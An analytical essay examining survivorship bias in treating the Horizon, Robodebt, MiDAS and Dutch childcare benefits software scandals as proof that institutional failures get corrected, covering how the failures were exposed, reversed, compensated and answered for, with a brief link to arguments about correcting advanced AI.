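# Survivorship bias in using corrected software scandals as evidence that failures are recoverable

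## Horizon, Robodebt and the argument that failures get corrected

Horizon in Britain and Robodebt in Australia were public-sector computer scandals. In each, a state body relied for years on wrong figures and used them to accuse people of stealing or owing money. Campaigners, journalists and courts eventually established that the figures were wrong, and the authorities then undid part of the damage. Using these cases as evidence that societies recover from such failures risks survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that came through a filter. A faulty system that nobody finds out about never becomes a scandal, so a list of scandals leaves out every failure that stayed hidden.

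### Horizon

The Post Office, which the British government owns, contracts self-employed sub-postmasters to run its local branches. In about September 1999 it began to install Horizon, an accounting system from the Japanese company Fujitsu, and by early 2002 every branch depended on it. Horizon kept each branch's books and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the actual count came to less than Horizon's figure, the sub-postmaster was contractually liable for the shortfall. Sub-postmasters had to trust Horizon's total, whereas under the old paper system, Meil notes in *The U.K. Post Office Scandal*, they had full access to the records.

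Many of the shortfalls were not real. The statutory Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before installation that the software could show losses or gains that did not exist. Both the first version, used until 2010, and its replacement sometimes did so. Some people at the Post Office knew this or should have known it, yet the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

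Many sub-postmasters with unexplained shortfalls covered them with their own money. Those who didn't pay risked suspension, the loss of their contract, a civil claim or a criminal charge, and in England and Wales the Post Office could prosecute them itself. In court it offered Horizon's figures as proof that money was missing and argued that only theft, false accounting or fraud could explain the shortfall.

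Defendants were in a poor position to contest the charges. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, and according to the Economics Observatory, the accused had no access to the internal data, including error logs, that might have provided such evidence. The Post Office also falsely told sub-postmasters that nobody else was having trouble. The Inquiry's chair thought it very likely that many defendants were charged with both theft and false accounting. He had little doubt that lawyers advised many of them to plead guilty to false accounting, because a theft conviction would probably have meant prison. Such a plea could put a confession on record even when no money had gone missing.

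The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry estimated that about 1,000 people across the United Kingdom were prosecuted and convicted on Horizon evidence. Another 50 to 60, possibly more, were prosecuted but not convicted. The Post Office brought its own prosecutions in England and Wales from 2000 to autumn 2013, and the authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland continued for some years after that. Press reports, including RTÉ's, give the span as 1999 to 2015. The Economics Observatory counts 236 people sent to prison.

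Far more people never went to court. The Post Office held many thousands responsible for losses that had not happened, and by mid-2025 about 10,000 people were eligible to claim redress. Families attribute thirteen suicides to the false shortfalls. The Inquiry's chair could not definitively find that the shortfalls caused all thirteen, but he did not rule it out. He also thought it almost impossible to say accurately how many people had suffered.

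### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme by which Australia's Department of Human Services tried to recover welfare overpayments. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a post on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), reproduces at length an overview of how it worked from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes. The department had for years compared the income that benefit recipients declared with the pay that employers reported to the tax office. It used to treat a mismatch as a reason for an official to review the file, and officials reviewed about 20,000 a year. Under the new scheme, the department aimed to process 866,857 mismatches from three past financial years with as little human involvement as possible. Pilots began in 2015, and the full online version began in September 2016.

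A recipient whose figures did not match received a letter telling them to go online and explain the difference. Some never replied, often because the letter went to an old address. Some could not find payslips from up to five years earlier. Others logged on and confirmed that the employer's total was right, without being warned what would follow. In all these cases the system used income averaging, which divided the total evenly among the fortnights of the period the employer had named, often the whole financial year. Wherever the average exceeded what a recipient could earn before losing benefit, the system treated that fortnight as overpaid and raised a debt. The department then pursued the debt, frequently with a 10 per cent penalty, by deducting money from current benefits, taking tax refunds or using debt collectors.

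Suppose a person earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the financial year, A$13,000 in total, then loses the job and spends the second half on benefit, earning nothing. Averaging spreads the A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights of the year, which gives A$500 for each, including the 13 in which the person truthfully reported no income.

Suppose a benefit rule, simpler than the real ones, lets a recipient earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, then takes away 50 cents for each dollar above that. With no income, the person was entitled to the full benefit. On the averaged figure, they should have lost 0.5 × (500 − 100) = A$200 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$2,600, and the penalty brings it to A$2,860. The person owes none of it. The annual total was correct, but it was spread over the wrong weeks. If the employer had reported the true dates of the job,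 the same division would have given A$1,000 for each fortnight worked and nothing for the rest.

Deanna Amato, whose test case led the government to admit in 2019 that the scheme was unlawful, had uneven income of this kind. She worked full-time for six months, then studied for six months on a student payment. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the Royal Commission, shows how common uneven earnings were. Among recipients who had any income, fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments and around 5 per cent of those on Newstart, the unemployment payment, earned a stable amount through the financial year.

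Australian law already tied benefits to a recipient's actual income in each fortnight. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had raised the conflict with averaging in late 2014, before the scheme began, but the scheme went ahead. Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2023), in *Robodebt*, report that more than a million current and former recipients got letters and 433,000 had debts raised against them. A Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, estimates that the illegitimate debts came to A$1.73 billion and that about 381,000 people were pursued for repayment. Some of them took out loans or sold their cars to pay, according to Moynihan's *Robodebt*, which also links at least two suicides to the scheme. Heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government stopped raising debts solely on averaged income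 in November 2019. In 2020 it decided to reduce the debts that rested on averaging to zero.

### Failure, exposure and correction

Horizon had defects in its code, whereas Robodebt's software did the division it was supposed to do, and the fault lay in treating the result as evidence of what someone had earned. Here, a long-running failure means a fault in a software system, or in the rule it applies, that an institution keeps acting on for years.

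A failure is exposed when people outside the institution can show publicly that the system, not its victims, was at fault. Complaints alone are not enough. Postmasters complained about Horizon almost as soon as they had it, and for years the Post Office could answer that they were careless or dishonest. Knowledge inside the institution is not enough either, since Fujitsu's staff knew about faults in Horizon before any branch used it.

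Correction means stopping the faulty practice and reversing the decisions it produced. Compensation is treated separately, as redress. Correction can come long after exposure. In December 2016 and January 2017, the Australian media carried many reports of people with demonstrably wrong debts. According to the Royal Commission's overview, as reproduced by barnoldlaw, Robodebt's unfairness and probable illegality became apparent at the start of 2017. If exposure dates from then, nearly three years passed before the practice stopped.

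Known scandals are long-running failures that outsiders have exposed and the press has widely reported. The hidden remainder is every long-running failure that nobody has exposed, including those that ended unnoticed, which are easy to forget. The Post Office retired the first version of Horizon in 2010, nine years before a High Court judge ruled on its reliability. If the sub-postmasters had lost or given up, the defects would have disappeared with the old software and the convictions would have stood.

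### The optimistic reading

On the optimistic reading, failures of this kind are generally recoverable because the known scandals were corrected. The version of the argument below is a reconstruction and is not taken from any particular author.

1. Serious software failures have occurred in public institutions, Horizon and Robodebt among them.
2. The institutions responsible defended the faulty systems for years.
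3. Outsiders nevertheless exposed the failures, and the authorities then corrected them.
4. So failures of this kind are recoverable.

The record shows that both institutions defended themselves for a long time, which gives the argument much of its force. The Post Office resisted postmasters, members of Parliament and about 555 litigants. According to Clarke and colleagues, Australia's Royal Commission found that senior executives had acted to "mislead and impede the Ombudsman", who was investigating Robodebt. An optimist may say that if outsiders could win against opponents like these, they should win more easily where an institution resists less.

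The case study *Algorithmic decision-making and system destructiveness* (2021) explains Robodebt's rise and fall by four processes: decision-makers pushed the change through with limited vision, the people in and around the system had little power to act, officials dismissed the evidence of harm, and a response from society eroded the scheme's legitimacy. An optimist could generalise this into a mechanism for correction, in which a system that hurts enough people provokes the opposition that ends it. Governments also have a motive to give way because, as Moynihan observes, Robodebt became a political burden on the party in office and a similar affair over child benefits brought down the Dutch government.

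The claim about exposure and correction treats the two as one event and leaves out people for whom correction came too late, such as those who died before the courts quashed their Horizon convictions. The meaning of "recoverable" matters more. If it means only that recovery can happen, one case is enough to prove it. If it means that recovery usually happens, the argument also depends on the premise that outsiders eventually expose most long-running failures. Horizon and Robodebt cannot support that premise, because outsiders succeeded in exposing both.

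Both Moynihan and Clarke and colleagues take the Australian case as a warning. Moynihan likens such cases to canaries in a coal mine for policymakers who hope to shrink public services by automating them. Clarke and colleagues doubt that any automated decision-making is acceptable where it can do people material harm without explanation or recourse. Both worry about how much damage automation can do before anyone stops it. Someone could share that worry and still believe that the damage is always stopped eventually, and the survivorship objection applies to that belief.

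### The objection, and why it matters for AI

Both cases are on record because outsiders exposed them. Every entry in a list of known scandals will have been exposed, whatever share of failures outsiders find. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the way cases enter a record is related to the outcome under study. Suppose that one country had ten long-running failures and another had two hundred, and that outsiders exposed eight in each. Newspaper readers in both countries would know of eight scandals, but they could not tell from those stories whether two or 192 failures remained hidden. The long institutional defence also weakens the optimist's case, because denials and reassurances that eventually failed for the Post Office and the Australian government may have worked for other institutions, leaving no scandal to count.

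The few-chances premise is the claim that with sufficiently advanced AI there may be only one or a few opportunities to notice and correct a serious failure. In Horizon and Robodebt, people did find and fix a faulty system, but only after years of damage, and the two cases don't show how many other faulty systems nobody has found. This limits their use as evidence for someone who doubts that having so few chances would be very dangerous.

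## How a hidden failure becomes a known scandal

A long-running failure can have thousands of victims and still stay out of public view. Before it becomes a known scandal, some of them usually have to suspect the system rather than themselves, find others in the same position, obtain records, pay for lawyers, win a public ruling and keep the press interested. If victims had an 80 per cent chance of completing each of these six steps, and success at one didn't affect the next, they would complete all six only 26 per cent of the time (0.8⁶). In real cases the steps overlap, and people who fail at one can try again, as they did for 20 years over Horizon.

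### Horizon

Some sub-postmasters never suspected the software. Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in Hampshire, rang the helpdesk about a £2,000 shortfall and saw it double as she followed the instructions. According to Thomson's *Bankruptcy, prosecution and disrupted livelihoods*, the first press report on Horizon, Hamilton still thought she was somehow at fault. She learned she wasn't alone only when other sub-postmasters contacted her after her conviction for false accounting.

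Alan Bates suspected Horizon early. In 2000 his branch in Llandudno, north Wales, showed a shortfall of £1,041.86 that he could not explain. He wrote to the Post Office three times, and in 2002 it wrote off the sum without giving a reason. When more shortfalls appeared, he refused to sign his weekly accounts because signing would have made him liable. The Post Office ended his contract in 2003 but never prosecuted him, so he had no conviction or guilty plea against him when he began to organise others.

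The victims took years to find one another. The National Federation of SubPostmasters could have put them in touch, but everyone Thomson interviewed said it had refused to help. One sub-postmaster had contacted Computer Weekly, a trade magazine for the IT industry, in 2002. Computer Weekly's *The British public are waking up to the scandal* dates the magazine's investigation from 2008, after a second victim got in touch. The magazine published Thomson's report, on seven sub-postmasters, in May 2009. The Post Office told her it had received no complaints, although it had corresponded about such losses with Bates and with another sub-postmaster's MP. The victims formed an action group that September, but according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the national press did not take up the story at first.

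A sub-postmaster who challenged Horizon without records or money could lose heavily. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, went to the High Court to contest a demand for £27,000. He could not afford lawyers, or an expert to read the system's logs. He had an email from a sub-postmaster at Callendar Square in Falkirk, who described one screen showing a £4 gain while the screen beside it showed a £13,000 loss on the same stock. The judge still found it "inescapable" that Horizon was working properly. Castleton ended up owing £321,000, mostly in legal costs, and filed for bankruptcy in 2007. Twelve years later, another High Court judge examined a fault that engineers had first seen at the Callendar Square branch. According to *How Software Bugs led to 'One of the Greatest Miscarriages of Justice'* in Communications of the ACM, the fault could enter a single transaction twice and leave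 the sub-postmaster apparently short.

The Post Office meanwhile held evidence that would have helped its accusers. Meil writes that its auditors, Ernst & Young, warned directors in 2011 that Fujitsu staff had unrestricted access to branch accounts. In 2016 a draft report by Deloitte concluded that people were probably altering accounts without sub-postmasters' approval. The Post Office suppressed both the warning and the report. Under pressure from MPs, it had hired the forensic accountants Second Sight in 2012, but it sacked them once it became worried about their conclusions.

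A joint claim by 555 sub-postmasters, led by Bates, finally worked. Years earlier, lawyers had warned him that the Post Office could keep him in court until his money ran out. This time a commercial litigation funder paid, in return for a share of any proceeds. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that the Post Office spent over £100 million of public money on its defence (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The funding let the claimants hire an IT expert, Jason Coyne, who identified 29 defects with a lasting financial effect. The Post Office eventually accepted 21 of them. In December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, ruled that the first version of Horizon "was not remotely robust". The Post Office agreed to pay £58 million, but most of it went on legal fees, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*.

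Fraser's judgment completed Horizon's exposure, but lasting public attention came later. According to Computer Weekly, the story first made a national front page when victims testified at the public inquiry, which began hearing evidence in February 2022. More than 10 million people watched the ITV drama *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* in the first week of January 2024. The government had Parliament annul the convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that May, four years after the judge's findings about the software became public.

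### Robodebt

Robodebt's victims found one another much faster, because the department wrote to large numbers of people within a few months. They took their stories to journalists, legal-aid lawyers and social media. Moynihan reports that some of the department's compliance officers had warned their managers in early 2016. Staff also told the national media that the department was imposing debts without proof. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, the umbrella body for welfare charities, asked the government to suspend the scheme, but getting a public ruling took three years.

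Recipients could appeal their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. From March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, held in several cases that averaged income did not prove a debt. The tribunal heard these first-level appeals in private and did not publish its decisions. The department cancelled or recalculated the debt in each case and did not appeal, which kept other recipients from learning that anyone had won. An appeal would have taken the case to the tribunal's upper level, which published its reasons, and perhaps then to the Federal Court.

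Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, then looked for a case that the government could not end by cancelling the debt. Early in 2019 it brought one for Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, but the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court little to decide. The department also cancelled the debt of the next claimant, Deanna Amato, but it had already taken her tax refund, so the court still had to decide whether the department owed her interest. In November 2019, before any judge had heard the full argument, the government conceded that her debt had no lawful basis, and the Federal Court made orders to that effect.

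### MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency switched on MiDAS, a system that compared what claimants and employers had reported. When the two disagreed, it could find the claimant guilty of fraud without an official reviewing the case, and the penalty was four times the disputed sum. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people had stopped using, then treated a failure to reply as grounds for a fraud finding. Lawyers for unemployed people noticed the surge in cases. In April 2015 a group of claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court, and later that year the agency stopped making fully automated findings. It later reviewed about 22,000 of them and found that 93 per cent were wrong.

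In the Netherlands, the courts were an obstacle for years. The tax authority demanded that parents repay a whole year's childcare benefit over small errors, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law. From 2013 the authority also used a risk-scoring model to help choose whom to check. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran a childcare agency, took up the cases of parents who had lost their benefits, and in March 2017 the Council of State ruled against the authority in one of them. That month Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the authority, advised her superiors that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents, but they did not follow her advice. The newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws made the affair a national story in 2018, and two members of parliament kept pressing ministers for documents. The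 Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing reading in October 2019, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

The table gives the main dates and the delays, counted from the start of each practice. The end date is when the institution stopped the practice. For Horizon, this is when the Post Office stopped bringing its own prosecutions.

| | Horizon | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
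|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | September 1999 | September 2016 (pilots from 2015) | October 2013 | 2013 (risk model; the strict rule was older) |
| First internal warning | Before installation | Late 2014 | No firm date | March 2017 (Palmen's memo) |
| First press report | May 2009 | December 2016 | By mid-2015 | 2018 (national coverage) |
| First adverse ruling | March 2019 (contracts); December 2019 (software) | March 2017 (unpublished) | 2016 (a judge let the federal suit proceed) | March 2017 |
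| End | Autumn 2013 | November 2019 | Second half of 2015 | October 2019 |
| Start to press | 9 years 8 months | 3 months | Under 2 years | About 5 years |
| Start to ruling | 19 years 6 months; 20 years 3 months | 6 months | 2 to 3 years | About 4 years |
| Start to end | About 14 years | 3 years 2 months | About 2 years | About 6 years |

The delays vary too much for an average to be meaningful. In the three cases with a dated internal warning, an insider had seen the problem before the press reported it, so ignorance inside the institution does not explain the delays in those cases. The gap was about two years for Robodebt and nearly ten for Horizon.

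The Post Office stopped prosecuting six years before it lost in court, and Michigan's agency stopped making automated findings before any judge had ruled on its conduct. In both cases, people who had already been punished still had to wait to clear their names.

### What kept the failures hidden

The false claim that nobody else was having trouble discouraged sub-postmasters and also affected how their cases were assessed. When the Post Office prosecuted Noel Thomas, who ran a branch on Anglesey, a fraud investigator at an accountancy firm prepared a report on his case. He reasoned that if Horizon were flawed, all 14,000 branches would be raising problems, "and not only a handful". He had no way to know how many sub-postmasters had complained or had quietly paid, but he added that he would want to inspect the branch's terminal before ruling out a fault. Thomas pleaded guilty to false accounting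 and spent his 60th birthday in prison.

Past convictions also counted as evidence that Horizon worked, so each sub-postmaster who lost in court, or pleaded guilty on a lawyer's advice, made the next one's story harder to believe. When another sub-postmaster, Julie Ford, blamed Horizon for her losses, a Post Office manager replied that the civil and criminal courts had "exonerated" the system, so the equipment could not be the cause. Thomson reports that Ford's accounts returned to normal after the Post Office replaced some of that equipment.

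Institutions also ended awkward cases by paying people or giving up claims against them. The Post Office wrote off Bates's loss and a £6,500 loss at the Callendar Square branch. After Martin Griffiths, a sub-postmaster whom it had falsely accused, took his own life in 2013, it paid his widow £140,000 in instalments and had her sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide*. The Australian department got a similar result without a secrecy clause when it reduced Masterton's debt to zero. Such concessions are especially effective at hiding failures because an institution has most reason to make them when it expects to lose. The published rulings therefore come mostly from weak challenges and make the system look better than it is.

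People without a strong case could expect harsher treatment. Computer Weekly's *Amnesia hides names of individuals behind Post Office's head on a spike* reports that Castleton's barrister told the public inquiry the Post Office had Castleton's "head put on a spike" to deter others. In 2015, while the Post Office was getting rid of Second Sight, the Post Office's general counsel sent Computer Weekly a threatening letter, according to the magazine's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

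The Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the records that might have settled the matter. Fujitsu staff entered known faults in a Known Error Log. According to Buckingham's *Horizon*, a software developer's account of the case, the Post Office did not widely disclose those errors in its proceedings against sub-postmasters. This mattered more in English criminal courts because of the presumption that computers work correctly.

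That presumption is fairly recent. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any malfunction had not affected the record. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament repealed the section in 1999. Since 2000, according to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the party relying on the record has had to prove that the computer was working only if the other side shows that it may not have been.

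The presumption's own contribution is open to dispute. The campaigning site Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports that there is no known case against a sub-postmaster in which anyone quoted it. If so, it was a background assumption that lawyers and judges already shared, and full disclosure might have defeated it. Repealing the presumption would not by itself ensure that a defendant received the error log.

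The government consulted on the presumption between January and April 2025. The presumption was still in force in March 2026, when peers debated an amendment on computer evidence. According to Parallel Parliament, one peer had left a meeting with the minister believing that she would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run cases, rather than through legislation. Another peer, Baroness Kidron, asked how someone accused because of a glitch could make their case without access to the system that produced the evidence.

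### Whether exposure was lucky

Bates's campaign could have failed at several points. The Post Office might have prosecuted him, as it did Hamilton and Thomas. The second victim might never have written to Computer Weekly, and the litigation funder might have turned down the claim. Someone who stresses these accidents will conclude that, with slightly worse luck, the country would still believe the sub-postmasters were thieves.

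An optimist can reply that several routes to exposure were open at once, so if Bates had given up, another sub-postmaster, an MP, an auditor or a journalist would have exposed the failure later. The best evidence on how varied such routes can be comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They drew the cases from shareholder lawsuits, filtered out those that looked frivolous, and read roughly 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed it. This was often not the person who became famous for doing so. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive whom the press called the whistleblower.

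In 152 of the cases, someone other than the company's own management or board revealed the fraud. Employees revealed 17 per cent of these, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) 14.5 per cent, the media and industry regulators 13 per cent each, and auditors 10.5 per cent. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator whose job includes preventing such frauds, revealed about 7 per cent. Incentives mattered, as employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14 per cent in other industries. In 82 per cent of the cases where an employee came forward by name, the employee afterwards claimed to have been fired, pushed out or moved to significantly different work.

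No single type of person dominates, but this doesn't establish that a fraud missed by one type will be caught by another. If each of six types of detector has an independent 20 per cent chance of catching any given fraud, at least one will catch it 74 per cent of the time. If instead each fraud is visible to only one type, which has a 20 per cent chance of catching it, and the frauds are spread evenly among the six, only 20 per cent will ever come out. In both scenarios, each type would be first to detect about a sixth of the known frauds. Telling the scenarios apart would require data on frauds that nobody ever caught, which Dyck and colleagues point out they cannot observe.

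Robodebt comes closer to showing that one route to exposure can replace another. Staff, charities, recipients and a tribunal member all objected within about a year, largely independently. When the government avoided a ruling in Masterton's case, Amato's was ready to follow. If hers had also failed, lawyers could have chosen from hundreds of thousands of other people with debts. It is hard to believe that the absence of one determined person would have kept the scheme's illegality hidden, though establishing it could easily have taken longer.

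The reply is weaker for Horizon. People tried most of the many routes to exposure and failed. Criminal defendants, Castleton in the civil courts, the auditors and Second Sight all came close to the truth without making it public in a form that the Post Office had to accept. The routes were not independent either. Computer Weekly's reporters worked with Bates's group, which then brought the lawsuit, and most of the routes depended on records that the Post Office and Fujitsu held. If every route needs the same records, adding more routes cannot raise the chance of exposure above the chance of obtaining them.

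Horizon had thousands of victims, so there were many chances for the fault to come to light. Computer Weekly did not run a story when it was contacted in 2002, but sub-postmasters all over the country had the same complaint, and one of them eventually wrote in. A fault that harmed thirty people would have had far fewer such chances, and the victims would have struggled to attract a litigation funder. Chances of exposure also run out over time, as victims die and institutions replace software and discard records. The judgment came 19 years after Bates's first shortfall, and he was still alive and campaigning by then.

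## What it means for a failure to be corrected

When the High Court ruled against Horizon in December 2019, sub-postmasters with convictions still had criminal records, and most of those who had paid for false shortfalls were still out of pocket. Someone who calls a failure corrected may mean that the institution has stopped the practice, reversed the decisions it produced or compensated the victims. They may also mean that the people responsible have answered for it, or that the cause has been removed so that the failure cannot recur. None of these can reverse some losses, such as a death.

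The earlier definition of correction covers only stopping and reversing. The other meanings matter because people often have them in mind when they hear that a scandal was put right, and Horizon and Robodebt were corrected much more fully in some senses than in others.

### Stopping the practice and reversing its decisions

The Post Office stopped its prosecutions in 2013, and the Australian government stopped Robodebt's income averaging in 2019. This protected future victims, but earlier victims still had their convictions and debts. A government can even make an unlawful practice lawful by changing the law retrospectively, without reversing any decisions.

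Robodebt's decisions were fairly easy to reverse because they mostly involved sums of money in one government's accounts. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judgment on the first class-action settlement, the government had recovered about A$751 million in unlawful debts. The government promised to withdraw the debts and refund the money, and had refunded A$707.9 million, or 94 per cent, by the time of the settlement. The court also declared that debt decisions based solely on averaged income were invalid.

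About 202,000 people in the same lawsuit got nothing from the settlement. The system had sent them letters, but officials had calculated their debts from payslips, bank statements and other information these people provided. The judge thought their claims would probably fail because the income figures used were accurate. On this view, correcting a faulty system means reversing the decisions that the fault made wrong, which may be fewer than the decisions the system led to.

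Horizon's convictions took longer to reverse. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024 quashed them in bulk, so sub-postmasters did not have to appeal individually, but the Ministry of Justice still had to find those convicted and check which cases qualified. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (March 2026) counted 37 people whom the ministry could not trace. Another 174 had received letters asking for information and might be too traumatised to reply. Some of these 211 people may not qualify, but the number is large compared with the estimated 1,000 convictions across the United Kingdom. Someone who never hears from the ministry may go on living as a convicted thief, and anyone it turns down cannot appeal to an independent body.

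The Department for Work and Pensions also prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters for benefit fraud, with support from the Post Office. In July 2026, Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* reported complaints that the department was slow to review those cases.

### Compensation

By 30 September 2026, the Horizon redress schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. That averages nearly £124,000 each, though individual payments vary widely. The total does not separate repayment of false shortfalls, which is a reversal, from compensation for what followed.

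The department also reports that 87 per cent of the claims received have been settled. That figure excludes victims who never claimed, and a settlement may still be unfair. The Business and Trade Committee found that claimants who wanted a full assessment of their losses under the main scheme, which the Post Office still ran, waited 450 days on average, two and a half times the target. First offers were often far too low, and one award rose from £20,000 to £854,000 on appeal. The government has since announced an independent review for people who accepted a fixed sum and now think it was too little. In *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, Hyde (2026) blames the slow and adversarial process largely on the Post Office's own approach rather than on its lawyers alone.

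Robodebt's victims have had two settlements. In the first, in 2021, the government agreed to pay A$112 million, including legal costs, on top of the refunds. This came to less than A$300 each for about 394,000 people. The judge considered it a very favourable deal, partly because the government had already paid most of the refunds. He also saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful.

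The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. These allowed the lawyers to allege misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong in which an official knowingly or recklessly acts unlawfully and harms someone. The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, of which A$475 million was for compensation. It did not admit liability, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). Beach (2026), the judge in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, set aside the 2021 settlement orders and approved the new deal that June. In 2021, it was reasonable to think that the victims had received about as much as the law would give them. They got more than four times that amount in additional compensation only because a second inquiry exposed what officials had known.

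Someone who paid an averaged debt can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving any further loss. Someone who never paid can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them in some other way. Claimants can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness and up to A$20,000 for distress and similar harm. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and payments for assessed claims are due to start in mid-2028. If the person in the earlier worked example had paid the false debt of A$2,860, they would have been due a full refund, a share of the 2021 settlement money and now perhaps A$1,750.

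The people affected would receive the new payment only if they had registered by May 2026. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that there were about 125,000 registered claimants, while an estimated 450,000 people were affected. Some of the others may have decided the sum was not worth the trouble, and some would not have qualified. But one objector told the court that vulnerable people were unlikely to realise they had to register, since the first settlement had not required it. Another pointed out that people in severe hardship had often been unable to see a doctor or keep the evidence an assessment would require. Any leftover compensation goes back to the government.

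Difficulty obtaining evidence, distrust of the institution and not knowing that a remedy exists helped keep these failures hidden, and they still exclude victims after exposure. Payment figures therefore describe the people who came forward better than they describe everyone who was harmed.

### Accountability

Seven years after the High Court's ruling, no one had yet faced a criminal trial over Horizon. Rowe, in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*, reports that detectives were focusing on 15 suspects among more than 50 people of interest, and had interviewed 12 of the 15 under caution. They had said they would need 210 investigators to have files ready for prosecutors by late 2027 or early 2028, but they had 135. Fujitsu had contributed nothing to the redress bill by March 2026, according to the Business and Trade Committee, and its income from public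 contracts was still growing.

Australia has finished its main investigations, but they achieved less than many victims wanted. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* reports that an official inspector found maladministration in that refusal, centred on a conflict of interest. After a new investigation, NACC (2026) announced in March 2026 that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

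Neither case went to prosecutors. According to NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, and important admissions could not be used in a criminal trial. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that anti-corruption commissions can override the privilege against self-incrimination, but in return the law bars prosecutors from using the compelled answers against the person who gave them. Compelling answers can therefore help a commission find out what happened but make punishment harder. A victim who had lost A$11,500 to the scheme called the decision "grossly disappointing" (Michael West Media, *‘Grossly disappointing’*, 2026).

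The two inquiries also reached different conclusions about Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister. The Royal Commission found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why advice that the scheme needed new legislation had disappeared. The anti-corruption commission found no corrupt conduct, reasoning that he was entitled to rely on his department. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) treats this as clearing him of the allegation. Whether accountability was achieved depends partly on whether a minister is responsible for failing to ask such questions.

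### Removing the cause

It is hard to say whether the cause of a failure has been removed, because that depends on how far back one looks. Robodebt's immediate cause, income averaging, has stopped. The anti-corruption commission looked further back, at the officials who misled Cabinet's advisers and the Ombudsman. It concluded that reforms to the budget process and to agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman should be enough to prevent the same type of corrupt conduct.

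That conclusion does not address automation itself. The University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes* puts part of the blame on officials no longer checking each data match. Another department could repeat that mistake with a different formula, even if its officials were completely honest. Chaney (2026), in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, called for stronger regulation of automated government decisions partly for this reason. Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek, in *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*, say that the government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, some only in principle, but this does not show that it has carried them out.

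British courts kept presuming that computers work properly for years after Horizon's faults were exposed. The Post Office still uses Horizon and, according to a headline linked from Rowe's article, has named replacements for Fujitsu to run it. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) provides a dashboard for the recommendations made so far, but the Inquiry had not published its final report when the police gave their update.

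A few years without a new scandal are weak evidence that the reforms removed the cause of the last one. A failure that began in 2020 and stayed out of the press for as long as Horizon did would not have been reported yet.

### Losses that nothing can reverse

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found a real possibility that Horizon led to thirteen suicides, while Hyde gives a figure of at least seven. Some sub-postmasters died before anyone cleared their names. Others left prison to find they had lost their homes and businesses. Money cannot give back the years they lost, even if it may replace a house.

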